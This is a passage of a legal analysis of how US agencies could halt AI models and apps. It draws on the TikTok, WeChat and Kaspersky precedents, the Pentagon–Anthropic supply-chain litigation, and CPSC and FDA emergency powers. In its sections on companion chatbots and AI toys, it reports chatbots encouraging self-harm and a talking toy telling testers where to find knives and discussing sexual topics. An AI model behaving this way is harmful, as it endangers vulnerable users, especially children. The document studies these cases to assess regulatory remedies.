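On 6 August 2020, Trump issued orders under IEEPA against TikTok, the video app from the Chinese company ByteDance, and WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app. Both orders gave the Commerce Department 45 days to specify which transactions were banned. Commerce barred app stores from offering the apps or their updates and barred American companies from carrying or hosting their traffic. Judges blocked all of these measures before they had much effect.

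| Ruling (all 2020) | Who sued | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| WeChat, San Francisco, 19 September | American users | Serious doubt that the ban respected free speech |
| TikTok, Washington, 27 September | The company | IEEPA's exemptions for information and personal communication |
| TikTok, Philadelphia, 30 October | Three people who made videos | The exemption for informational materials |
| TikTok, Washington, 7 December | The company | Both exemptions, and failure to consider alternatives |

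In the WeChat case, Judge Laurel Beeler found that many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. She thought the government had considerable evidence about China in general but only modest evidence about WeChat itself. Officials also had the obvious lesser option of keeping the app off government devices.

The TikTok judges did not need to decide the free speech question. The government argued that it was regulating ByteDance's business dealings, not users' videos. Judge Carl Nichols found that cutting off the services behind the app would stop Americans from sharing videos, and so would indirectly regulate informational materials. The rulings were all preliminary injunctions, and no appeals court ruled on the merits because President Biden revoked both orders in June 2021.

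Lawyers for a Chinese chatbot company would start from Nichols's reasoning, since text sent from a server in Hangzhou to a reader in Ohio looks like an import of information. But Treasury's sanctions regulations generally deny the exemption to material that does not yet exist when the parties make their deal, and a chatbot composes its reply only after the user asks. An open-weight model may be safer from IEEPA than a hosted one because its weights are complete before anyone downloads them. Export law similarly favours open-weight models through its exclusion for published software.

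### The TikTok statute

Congress avoided the exemption by passing a new law, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Biden signed on 24 April 2024. The act barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it within 270 days.

The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline, with no justice dissenting. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It accepted the government's concern that China might obtain data on 170 million American users. Because that concern was unrelated to what people posted, the Court treated the law as content-neutral and applied only the middle level of First Amendment review. It stressed that its holding was narrow. Trump then suspended enforcement repeatedly through 2025 while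 the parties negotiated a sale.

The act also has a general part, which the President can apply to other apps from companies that China, Russia, Iran or North Korea controls. It would work poorly in an emergency because the President must give public notice and report to Congress at least 30 days before making the required finding, and the company then has 270 days to sell. It also suits chatbots poorly because it covers services with more than a million monthly users on which people can see content that other users post. A chatbot normally shows users only their own conversations, though the act might apply if the company added a public feed of shared chats.

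### Kaspersky in two steps

The government dealt with Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, first as a customer and then as a regulator. On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security issued a binding operational directive, a compulsory instruction to civilian federal agencies about their own computer systems. Agencies had 30 days to find Kaspersky products, 60 to plan their removal and 90 to start removing them. The department was concerned that Russian intelligence might exploit the software, which had deep access to every machine it protected. Kaspersky could reply in writing, and it sued. By then Congress had passed a government-wide ban. In November 2018 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that ban and rejected the company's argument that the ban was legislative punishment.

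The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018, now issues these directives, including a faster kind called the emergency directive. On 13 December 2020, within hours of learning that hackers had compromised SolarWinds' network-management software, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect it at once. An emergency directive could also take a faulty AI model off civilian agencies' systems overnight. It would not bind hospitals, banks or members of the public, and it would not cover the Pentagon's systems.

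Commerce took the second step on 20 June 2024, when it prohibited Kaspersky from selling its antivirus and security software in the United States or to Americans anywhere. The company had to stop new sales on 20 July but could supply updates until 29 September, which gave existing users time to find a replacement. Commerce did not ban use of the software and said that people who kept using it would face no penalty.

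Commerce banned Kaspersky under its rules on information and communications technology and services, which grew out of an IEEPA order that Trump signed in May 2019. The rules let the department prohibit or put conditions on a transaction that poses an "undue or unacceptable risk" and involves technology from a supplier that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. China and Russia are both listed as adversaries. The department normally sends the supplier an initial determination and allows 30 days for a reply. The Kaspersky ban, the first under these rules against a single company, followed a long investigation and came nearly seven years after federal agencies were ordered to remove the company's software.

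### Could the same rules reach a Chinese model?

On paper, Commerce's rules could reach deployed AI models. They cover software updates and the hosting of apps for consumers to download, and they name artificial intelligence among the technologies covered. A risk to "the security and safety of United States persons" is enough, which is broad enough to cover an AI system that helps criminals or encourages self-harm. For a hosted service such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot, which stores conversations in China, Commerce could reuse the data argument from the TikTok case almost unchanged, since it succeeded there. But Commerce would also have to deal with the informational-materials exemption in IEEPA, the statute that authorizes the rules. Antivirus software was an easier first target partly because people don't generally think of it as informational material.

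Chinese open-weight models are harder to restrict. Many American companies run copies on their own servers and send nothing to China, so Commerce couldn't base a ban on data reaching China. The rules cover technology that an adversary's company designed or developed, so Commerce could still try to stop American cloud companies from offering the models, but it would need to identify another risk, perhaps that the developer had trained in a hidden weakness. Blocking updates, as Commerce did with Kaspersky, would also be less effective. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but a downloaded model doesn't need them.

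Through the end of 2025, official action against Chinese models was mostly limited to government devices. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025, and New York followed in February. Commerce Department bureaus told their staff not to use it. In December, Congress told the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. By the end of the year, Commerce had not used its supply-chain rules to ban any AI model from the general market.

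### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The best-tested supplier exclusion involving AI concerns an American company. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in late 2025 it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's executives until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. The company publicly refused on 26 February.

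The Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) records that at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February Trump posted an order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Several agencies cut off access the same day. The formal letters reached Anthropic on 4 March, and the next day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove the products.

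The letters relied on two different statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March.

The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and protects national security systems, such as those for intelligence and command. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic on 26 March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August. She read the definition as aimed at covert acts and hacking, not at a supplier who argues openly over contract terms. The government had also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon had skipped safeguards that Congress and its own rules required. It never explained which less intrusive measures it had considered, and the risk assessment came from the official negotiating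 the contract with Anthropic, although the regulations assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Government lawyers admitted that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company.

Lin also found two constitutional violations. First, she held that the government was punishing speech, because Hegseth and Trump had attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology and the Pentagon's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust. Second, the government had given Anthropic no notice or chance to respond beforehand. An emergency had excused the missing hearing in the cases on poultry and strip mining, but Lin saw no emergency here. On 4 March, the day the designation arrived, the Pentagon's negotiator had emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here".

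The second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, was enacted by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It defines supply chain risk more broadly, covering the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. Suppliers are normally entitled to notice and 30 days to respond, but an agency head can postpone both for an urgent national-security reason. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for an emergency stay, which the court denied on 8 April. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during an active conflict, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case file in the Clearinghouse litigation archive.

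On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on the merits in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Katsas writing for the majority and Judge Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform national-security functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On speech, the majority concluded that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, according to a legal blog's summary (Reason, 2026, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*).

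The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains only part of the split between the courts, which also disagreed about the government's motive and about whether anyone had real grounds to expect tampering. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key terms when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. Rozenshtein, whose analysis of the June export order appears earlier, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

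Lin's evidence on motive is strong, and much of it comes from the officials' own posts. The D.C. Circuit's position is easier to defend if the Pentagon is seen as a buyer choosing what to put in its weapons and networks. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably agree. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. Lin's ruling stops the government from enforcing the § 3252 designation and Trump's order to the agencies, although Axios expected an appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

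Neither designation stopped the public from using Claude, but the commercial damage spread well beyond the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a rival model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

The case also showed that an order to the developer may not stop every copy of a hosted model. Once the Pentagon or its contractor has installed Claude on a classified system, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or turn it off. If an agency had found a dangerous fault in Claude and ordered Anthropic to stop it, those copies would have kept running until the customer removed them.

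### The Defense Production Act

At the February meeting Hegseth had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions, but he never did. Lin found the threat hard to reconcile with the designation, because using the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

Title I of the act lets the President require companies to accept and prioritize contracts that national defence needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That power compels a company to supply something, whereas an emergency stop would halt supply. Title I also lets the President allocate materials and services, and a lawyer might stretch that power to cover an order withdrawing a model from civilian use. But the act forbids using it to control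 general distribution in the civilian market unless the President finds that the material is scarce and critical and that defence needs cannot be met otherwise. Computing power might qualify in a crisis, but a model hardly seems scarce when it can easily serve another customer.

Most of the act was due to lapse on 30 September 2026, after an extension described in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), though a few provisions have no expiry date. A House bill would have added five years. On 22 October, Trump invoked the act to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). His memorandum used federal purchasing and financing powers that had been due to lapse, so Congress had presumably extended them by then.

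### Are code, weights and answers speech?

The WeChat users won on free speech grounds, and Legion LegalTech hinted at a similar argument against the June export order. Any company facing a shutdown order would raise it, so the government needs an answer before signing one.

The law is most settled on source code, the form of a program that people write and read. In the 1990s the government required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held in 1999 that this was unconstitutional censorship, but the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court reached a similar view in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), reasoning that programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The qualification that matters most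 for AI comes from *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The appeals court in New York agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did when run.

Weights are further from expression than source code, because people download them to run them and don't read billions of numbers to learn what the developer thinks. But researchers do publish weights so that others can study them, and a court that protects a cryptographer's program might be reluctant to deny a scientist's model any protection. A reasonable guess is that courts will give weights some protection and apply the *Corley* approach.

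At least three parties could claim speech rights in a model's answers. The company can say that it shaped the replies, the user writes the prompts, and the reader has a right to receive information whoever produced it. The Supreme Court recognized the reader's right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a case about communist propaganda mailed from abroad. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, ruled in a lawsuit over a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI companion. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. This is awkward for an agency dealing with Example B, the companion chatbot, because users can still object to losing the conversations even though the company's own claim may be weak.

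Lutnick's June order covered both foreigners abroad and foreigners living in the United States. The Supreme Court has held that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, so they add little to the First Amendment argument. Foreigners living in the United States do have those rights.

### Would a shutdown be a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech before it happens, and courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart concurred because he could not say that disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. The government has won at least one such case in a trial court, in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article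 on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

An order switching off a chatbot prevents future text, but so does closing a printing works because of a gas leak. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop that customers were using for prostitution. The First Amendment did not bar the closure because it was aimed at conduct that had nothing to do with books. The government would want an order against a chatbot to resemble that closure, and whether it does depends on the harm. An order against a model that runs commands on other people's computers looks much like a safety closure. The comparison fails if the harm is that the model explains something, or tells a lonely person something cruel, because the words themselves are then the harm.

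### What the government would have to show

If a court sees the order as aimed at a function, it would apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which upheld a ban on burning draft cards. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the restriction must burden speech no more than that interest requires. A total shutdown is vulnerable on the second requirement, because a judge would ask why officials had not ordered tighter filters or the removal of one capability. Beeler asked the same kind of question about WeChat. TikTok's opponents did better partly because Congress had spent years on the problem and offered the owner a way to keep the app running. An agency that acts within days of a report will have less evidence in its record, which it can partly offset by limiting how long the order lasts.

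If the court decides that the order targets content, the government must show that it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. For a true prior restraint the burden is heavier, closer to Stewart's standard of near-certain disaster. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors, the Supreme Court also required a licensing body to decide quickly, go to court itself and carry the burden of proof there. The June letter to Anthropic met none of those conditions, since it gave no date for a decision and left it to others to sue.

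A developer could also use the *Bernstein* argument against an order not to post its weights. To justify such an order, officials would need evidence about that model's abilities and a reason to think people could not already get those abilities from another available model.

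## Consumer product safety: imminently hazardous products and AI toys

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which Congress created in 1972, has to show that a product itself may injure people, whereas export controls and supplier bans depend on who might obtain a product or who controls its maker. The CPSC oversees roughly 10,000 types of household goods, from cribs to lawn mowers. In January 2026 three senators asked it what it was doing about toys that talk to children through AI models. The agency replied that it deals only with physical injury. Its power over a dangerous chatbot depends largely on whether that reading of its statute is right.

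### Section 12 and section 15

Section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, covers products that present an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". The section does not define "imminent", and courts have had few occasions to define it. To use the power, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must sue in a federal district court. It can sue the manufacturer, distributor or retailer, and it can also proceed against the goods themselves to have them seized. The judge may grant any temporary or permanent relief needed to protect the public, including a recall, repairs, refunds and public warnings. Unlike the Environmental Protection Agency when it suspends a pesticide, the Commission does not have to weigh the costs of that relief against its benefits before suing.

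Under a 2008 amendment to section 15, once the Commission has notified the manufacturer and filed a section 12 suit, it can, without holding a hearing, order the company to stop distributing the product and to warn the public. On paper, it could do so the same day it files. It must rescind the order if the judge decides that the product is not imminently hazardous. This power falls somewhere between the mine inspector's order and the workplace inspector's petition to a judge, because the Commission has to go to court but does not have to win there before acting.

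That order covers only distribution and warnings. The Congressional Research Service's 2018 legal analysis, *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, found no express authority for the Commission to order repairs or refunds at that stage, though the Commission can ask the judge for them.

Section 15 is the ordinary route, and it does not require imminent harm. It applies to a "substantial product hazard", meaning a breach of a safety rule or a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. The Commission can order the company to repair or replace the product or refund its price, but only after offering a formal hearing. During that proceeding, the Commission or the Attorney General can ask a court for a preliminary injunction against further distribution. Under the U.S. Code, each injunction lasts at most 30 days, but the court can extend it 30 days at a time.

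### Four lawsuits and thousands of recalls

Agency officials told Congress's auditors for a 2014 report that the Commission had tried to use its imminent-hazard power once, against lawn darts, and had failed. The Congressional Research Service found three more attempts in court records, but no case in which a judge had declared a product imminently hazardous.

| Product | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
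| Baseball pitching machines | July 1977 | Settled by consent decree in May 1979 |
| The Zipper, a fairground ride | 1977 | Judge held that the ride was a consumer product and left the hazard undecided |
| Lawn darts | 1986 | Unsuccessful; the agency banned them by rule in 1988 |
| All-terrain vehicles | December 1987 | Settled the same day; final decree in April 1988 |

All four attempts came before the 2008 amendment, so none of them tested the order that the Commission can now issue on filing.

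The largest case concerned all-terrain vehicles, which were involved in an estimated 347 deaths and about 86,000 injuries treated in emergency rooms in 1986. The Commission had opened a rulemaking in May 1985, then decided to sue under section 12 and negotiated with the industry while it prepared the case. The Justice Department filed the suit on 30 December 1987 against the major distributors, including Honda and Yamaha, which signed preliminary settlements that day. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *ATV Consent Decree* (1988) followed on 28 April and ran for ten years.

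The decree stopped sales of new three-wheelers. For four-wheelers it relied on warning labels, free training and a promise by the distributors to use their "best efforts" to keep adult-size machines from children under 16. The D.C. Circuit's *Consumer Federation of America v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1993) reports that in December 1988 undercover investigators found about 70% of Virginia dealers giving age advice that contradicted the decree, and that a national survey the next summer found 56% doing so. It also reports that compliance improved after the distributors agreed to drop dealers who repeatedly broke the rules.

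Injuries fell to about 52,000 in 1990, most sharply for three-wheelers. The decree can't account for the whole decline, because the comparison starts two years before it. But the distributors could enforce the sales ban themselves, while the age limit depended on what thousands of dealers told parents. An age limit on a companion chatbot would similarly depend on app stores, and on children giving their real ages.

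The Commission took more than two and a half years to go from its first notice to the lawsuit, and the last day went quickly because the parties already had a deal. Most product-safety cases end in a deal without a lawsuit. A company that learns of a serious hazard must report it, generally within 24 hours. Under the Commission's Fast Track program, a company that volunteers a recall avoids a preliminary finding against its product, and the staff aim to approve its plan within 20 days. A contested recall is slower because the company can demand a hearing and then go to court. The proceeding the Commission began in 2012 was only the second of this kind in 11 years. The Congressional Research Service suggests that section 12 suits are rare partly because an imminent hazard is harder to prove than a substantial one and the remedies are similar.

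The Commission can warn the public even if a company refuses to cooperate. In April 2021, after a child's death, it told households with small children or pets to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, but agreed to a recall less than three weeks later. The agency's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said in *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair* (2026) that it issued a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025.

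### Is an AI model an "article"?

The Commission can act only against consumer products. CPSC's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2011), the agency's compilation of the statute, defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof", produced or distributed for sale to consumers or for their personal use or enjoyment. The definition excludes cars, aircraft, medical devices, food and several other products, which are left to other agencies. It does not mention software.

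Courts read the definition broadly because it protects people from injury. The second half of the definition covers products that people lease or receive as gifts, so it makes no difference that most people use chatbots for free. The Zipper ruling also helps the government, because passengers on a fairground ride use a machine that they neither buy nor own and that somebody else operates, roughly as users of a hosted model do.

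But the Zipper was still a machine, and the word "article" is the obstacle to applying the statute to software. The D.C. Circuit has read it to mean a distinct article of commerce. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in tariff law are material things and do not include digital files sent over the internet. That ruling concerns a different statute and doesn't bind a court reading this one, but lawyers for an app developer would probably cite it first.

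CPSC staff made a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), which the commissioners had neither reviewed nor accepted. The staff wrote that no statute authorized the agency to regulate AI applications specifically, but that it had authority over consumer products with AI built into them. They were also concerned that such products could change after sale, through learning or updates sent over the internet.

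The imminent-hazard power fits best where a model controls a physical product. If a household robot's model makes it drop a pan of hot oil, the robot is an article, the burn is a physical injury and the model is part of what the owner bought. A talking toy is also an article. Its maker might argue that a model on a remote server is a service and not a component, but the Commission could answer that the toy is the product and talking is its function.

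Phone apps and chatbots on websites are much harder to bring within the definition. A phone is an article, and an app that comes installed on it might count as a component, but the developer of an app that the owner downloads later did not make or sell the phone. In the Florida lawsuit against Character.AI, the judge let product-liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. The decision shows that a judge can treat an app as a product, but it applied state injury law, which has no "article" requirement, so it does not give the Commission jurisdiction. Model weights downloaded without a device are in the same position as a downloaded app.

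Where the Commission has jurisdiction, the remedy can be a software update. In May 2014 Nest Labs recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because a feature that let people silence the alarm by waving could delay a real warning. The company disabled the feature through an update over Wi-Fi, so owners did not have to return their alarms. A recall of an AI toy could similarly use an update to turn off open-ended conversation while keeping the songs and games.

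### The senators' letter and the agency's reply

In November 2025 the U.S. Public Interest Research Group, a consumer group, reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy and running on an OpenAI model, had told testers where to find knives and discussed sexual topics. Within days OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access and FoloToy suspended sales. In December Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal wrote to FoloToy, Mattel and four other toy makers about their safeguards (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys*, 2025).

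On 15 January 2026 Senators Klobuchar, Cantwell and Markey wrote to Feldman about AI toys. Their letter cited parents whose children had died after conversations with chatbots. The senators asked how many AI toys were in circulation, what independent testing they went through before sale, and whether the agency needed more authority from Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee published the letter and announced it in *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*.

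Feldman replied on 13 February that the agency's mission had traditionally concerned physical injury and that extending it to psychological harm would be a novel expansion, according to the law firm blog Retail Consumer Products Law. Three days later he told the toy industry that the CPSC "is not a content regulator". He excluded mental, emotional and psychological harm from its remit, along with physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". In law, a proximate cause is one close enough to the injury to carry responsibility for it.

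He did claim clear authority over AI toys that pose an unreasonable risk of physical injury, and he reminded manufacturers of their duty to report harm. But he said the agency had so far found no evidence that AI in toys had injured any child.

### Does the statute require a physical cause?

The statute's wording is broader than Feldman's. Section 12 requires a risk of death, serious illness or severe personal injury. The act's definition of "risk of injury" covers death, personal injury, and serious or frequent illness. Neither passage contains the word "physical" or specifies how the injury must occur, so a government lawyer could argue that a product that talks children toward suicide presents a risk of death.

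The agency's practice gives that argument some support. The Congressional Research Service points out that a product can be defective because of its labels or instructions. If a chainsaw's manual described the wrong way to start it, the company could face a recall even if the saw worked perfectly and the harm came through words. The agency can also act when a person's decision comes between the product and the injury. Much of the all-terrain vehicle decree was about parents choosing to let children ride machines built for adults.

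The argument is strongest for a toy that gives practical directions. If a toy tells a four-year-old where the matches are and the child is burned, the injury is physical and the toy was operating as designed. Even Feldman's wording might cover that case, because talking is part of the toy's operation.

The case for using imminent-hazard powers is weaker where a companion chatbot encourages self-harm over weeks of conversation. The company would argue that the harm came from the chatbot's words and the user's decisions, and judges have been reluctant to treat ideas as defective products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a guidebook and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court in San Francisco refused to apply product-liability law to the book's contents. A companion chatbot differs from a book because it answers one person,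 keeps the conversation going and may respond to signs of distress, all of which look more like the operation of a machine. That difference seems important, but an order based on a chatbot's words would still face free-speech objections.

Feldman probably has the better reading for distress or dependence with no bodily harm. "Severe personal injury" appears in a list with death and serious illness, and the agency has regulated physical hazards for half a century. Courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation just because a statute is unclear, so a judge could disagree with him, or with a future chairman who took the opposite view.

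A section 12 case may never reach a judge, because only the Commission can file one and courts almost never review an agency's decision not to sue. Endangered workers can sue if the Secretary of Labor arbitrarily fails to act, but parents have no equivalent right.

### The same companion in a toy and in an app

Example B, the companion chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm, comes out differently depending on what it runs in.

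If an AI model runs in a toy, the Commission has jurisdiction over the toy. It would need evidence that the risk was imminent, and a few transcripts of the toy urging a child toward self-harm might be enough for a judge to order temporary relief. The Commission's own order could stop sales on the day it filed, but toys already in homes would keep talking until the maker agreed to a fix or the judge ordered one. Either fix could then take effect quickly, because the maker could shut off the toy's server connection. The order would have to go to the toymaker, because the company that supplies the model is probably not the toy's manufacturer, distributor or retailer. If the toymaker were a small foreign firm that ignored the order, retailers could still stop selling the toy. The model's supplier would not have to cut off the toy's access, though it could choose to, as OpenAI did with Kumma.

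If the same companion runs in a phone app, the Commission would very likely have no case, because no article is involved. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is more likely to handle the app.

Retailers and a state have so far gone further than the CPSC on toys. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to pull two of the toys the campaigners had tested, and California will pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16 from 1 January, according to the trade blog toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026). Maryland legislators proposed a bill in February that would require child-safety assessments before sale and allow mandatory recalls.

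### Who decides at the Commission

Feldman wrote to the senators as the only commissioner in office. President Trump had removed the three Democratic members in May 2025, and a fourth commissioner left that August. The statute provides for five members and normally requires three for a quorum. It makes some allowance for vacancies, but not for a commission of one. The agency kept announcing recalls that companies had agreed to, but any company facing a section 12 suit in that period could have argued that one person had no power to file it.

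The CPSC regained its quorum on 8 September 2026, when Brien Lorenze was sworn in three weeks after Karen Sessions, according to its *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). With three members, it can vote on a lawsuit within an afternoon.

Members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) are no longer independent of the President in the way Congress intended. The statute lets the President remove a commissioner only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, but on 22 September the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states upheld the 2025 dismissals of commissioners (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026)). A judge closed the case on 30 November, citing that decision and a June Supreme Court ruling that the President could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission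 at will (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026)).

A President could now get a section 12 suit against an AI toy filed quickly, or prevent one. Feldman has described his approach to AI as consistent with the administration's policy of promoting American AI and avoiding rules that impede it. The agency may also have fewer people to build a case. Consumer Reports' *Demand a Stronger Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), a petition based on the magazine's own investigation, describes an agency that has lost staff and become slower, with important safety rules stalled or withdrawn. The agency has issued a record number of recalls and warnings, but a recall that a company has agreed to takes far less work than a lawsuit over what an AI toy said.

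## Medical devices: FDA stop orders and health chatbots

The consumer product statute leaves medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA has two advantages over the CPSC in stopping a chatbot. Its statute clearly covers some software, and it can order a company to stop distributing a dangerous device without a court order. But FDA's power applies only to medical devices, and whether a chatbot is one depends mostly on the use its maker intends.

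### Four emergency powers

Congress gave FDA separate emergency powers over devices, drugs and food, all in Title 21 of the U.S. Code.

| Power | What officials must find | When the company gets a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Order to stop distributing a device, § 360h(e) | Reasonable probability of serious, adverse health consequences or death | Within 10 days of the order |
| Device ban that takes effect on proposal, § 360f(b) | Unreasonable, direct and substantial danger to individuals' health | Afterwards, with no fixed date |
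| Suspension of a drug's approval, § 355(e) | Imminent hazard to the public health | Afterwards, on an expedited basis |
| Suspension of a food plant's registration, § 350d(b) | Reasonable probability of serious adverse health consequences or death | Within two business days |

Only the drug power requires an imminent hazard. To stop a device, FDA must find a reasonable probability of grave harm, but it does not have to show that the harm would occur before an ordinary proceeding could finish.

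Under the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies* section, a company that receives a stop order must stop distributing the device at once and tell health professionals and facilities such as hospitals to stop using it. After the hearing, FDA can extend the order to a recall, but it cannot recall a device from individuals and can only make sure that they are told about the risk. FDA's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations also give the company a chance to consult the agency before the order goes out, which the statute does not require.

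The U.S. Code's *Banned devices* section gives FDA the more drastic power. FDA normally bans a device by writing a regulation, which takes a long time. But if the danger is direct and substantial, a proposed ban can take effect the day FDA publishes it, as long as FDA notifies the manufacturer first. A company has 30 days to challenge a final ban in a federal appeals court, but it can't use that route against a proposed ban already in force and would need some other basis for suing.

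FDA gained the power to ban devices in 1976 and had completed only three bans by the end of 2020: artificial hair fibres for implanting in the scalp, powdered medical gloves, and electric-shock devices for people who injure themselves. The D.C. Circuit threw out the third ban in 2021 because FDA had forbidden one use of a device that remained legal for others. Congress amended the law in December 2022 so that FDA can ban a single intended use. FDA could now, in principle, forbid a company to offer a chatbot for treating depression without banning its other uses.

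Only the Secretary of Health and Human Services can use the drug power, and under the U.S. Code only the FDA Commissioner can use the food-plant power. Neither device power is restricted to one official in this way. No one could use the food and drug powers against a chatbot, but their history is better documented than that of the device powers.

### A diabetes drug and a peanut plant

Phenformin lowered blood sugar in adults with diabetes but could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. On 22 April 1977 the Health Research Group, a consumer organization, asked the Secretary to suspend the drug. FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings and held a public hearing in May. On 25 July the Secretary suspended phenformin's approval and gave the companies 90 days to end general marketing.

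According to the order, phenformin was likely to kill between 4 and 60 patients a month, and between 10 and 700 could die while the ordinary process ran for another six to twelve months. Seven doctors and six patients sued to keep the drug, arguing that the data had long been available and that nothing had suddenly become urgent. Judge Corcoran's *Memorandum and Order* rejected the idea that an imminent hazard must be a crisis, borrowing Leventhal's reasoning from the pesticide cases. He accepted an estimate with a seventyfold range and old data that FDA had recently re-analysed.

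Corcoran also approved the slow wind-down. The Secretary had weighed the risk to existing patients of losing the drug abruptly, and had arranged a limited supply for the few for whom the benefits outweighed the danger. The statute mentioned neither a wind-down nor a limited supply, but Corcoran thought the power to suspend implied both. An official who had to close a chatbot that many distressed people talk to every day could cite the phenformin case to support a phased closure.

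FDA's general definition of "imminent hazard," in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions*, is similarly broad. It applies when a product creates a situation that officials should correct immediately and not let continue during a hearing. Officials can declare an imminent hazard at any point in the chain of events leading to harm, even before anyone has been hurt.

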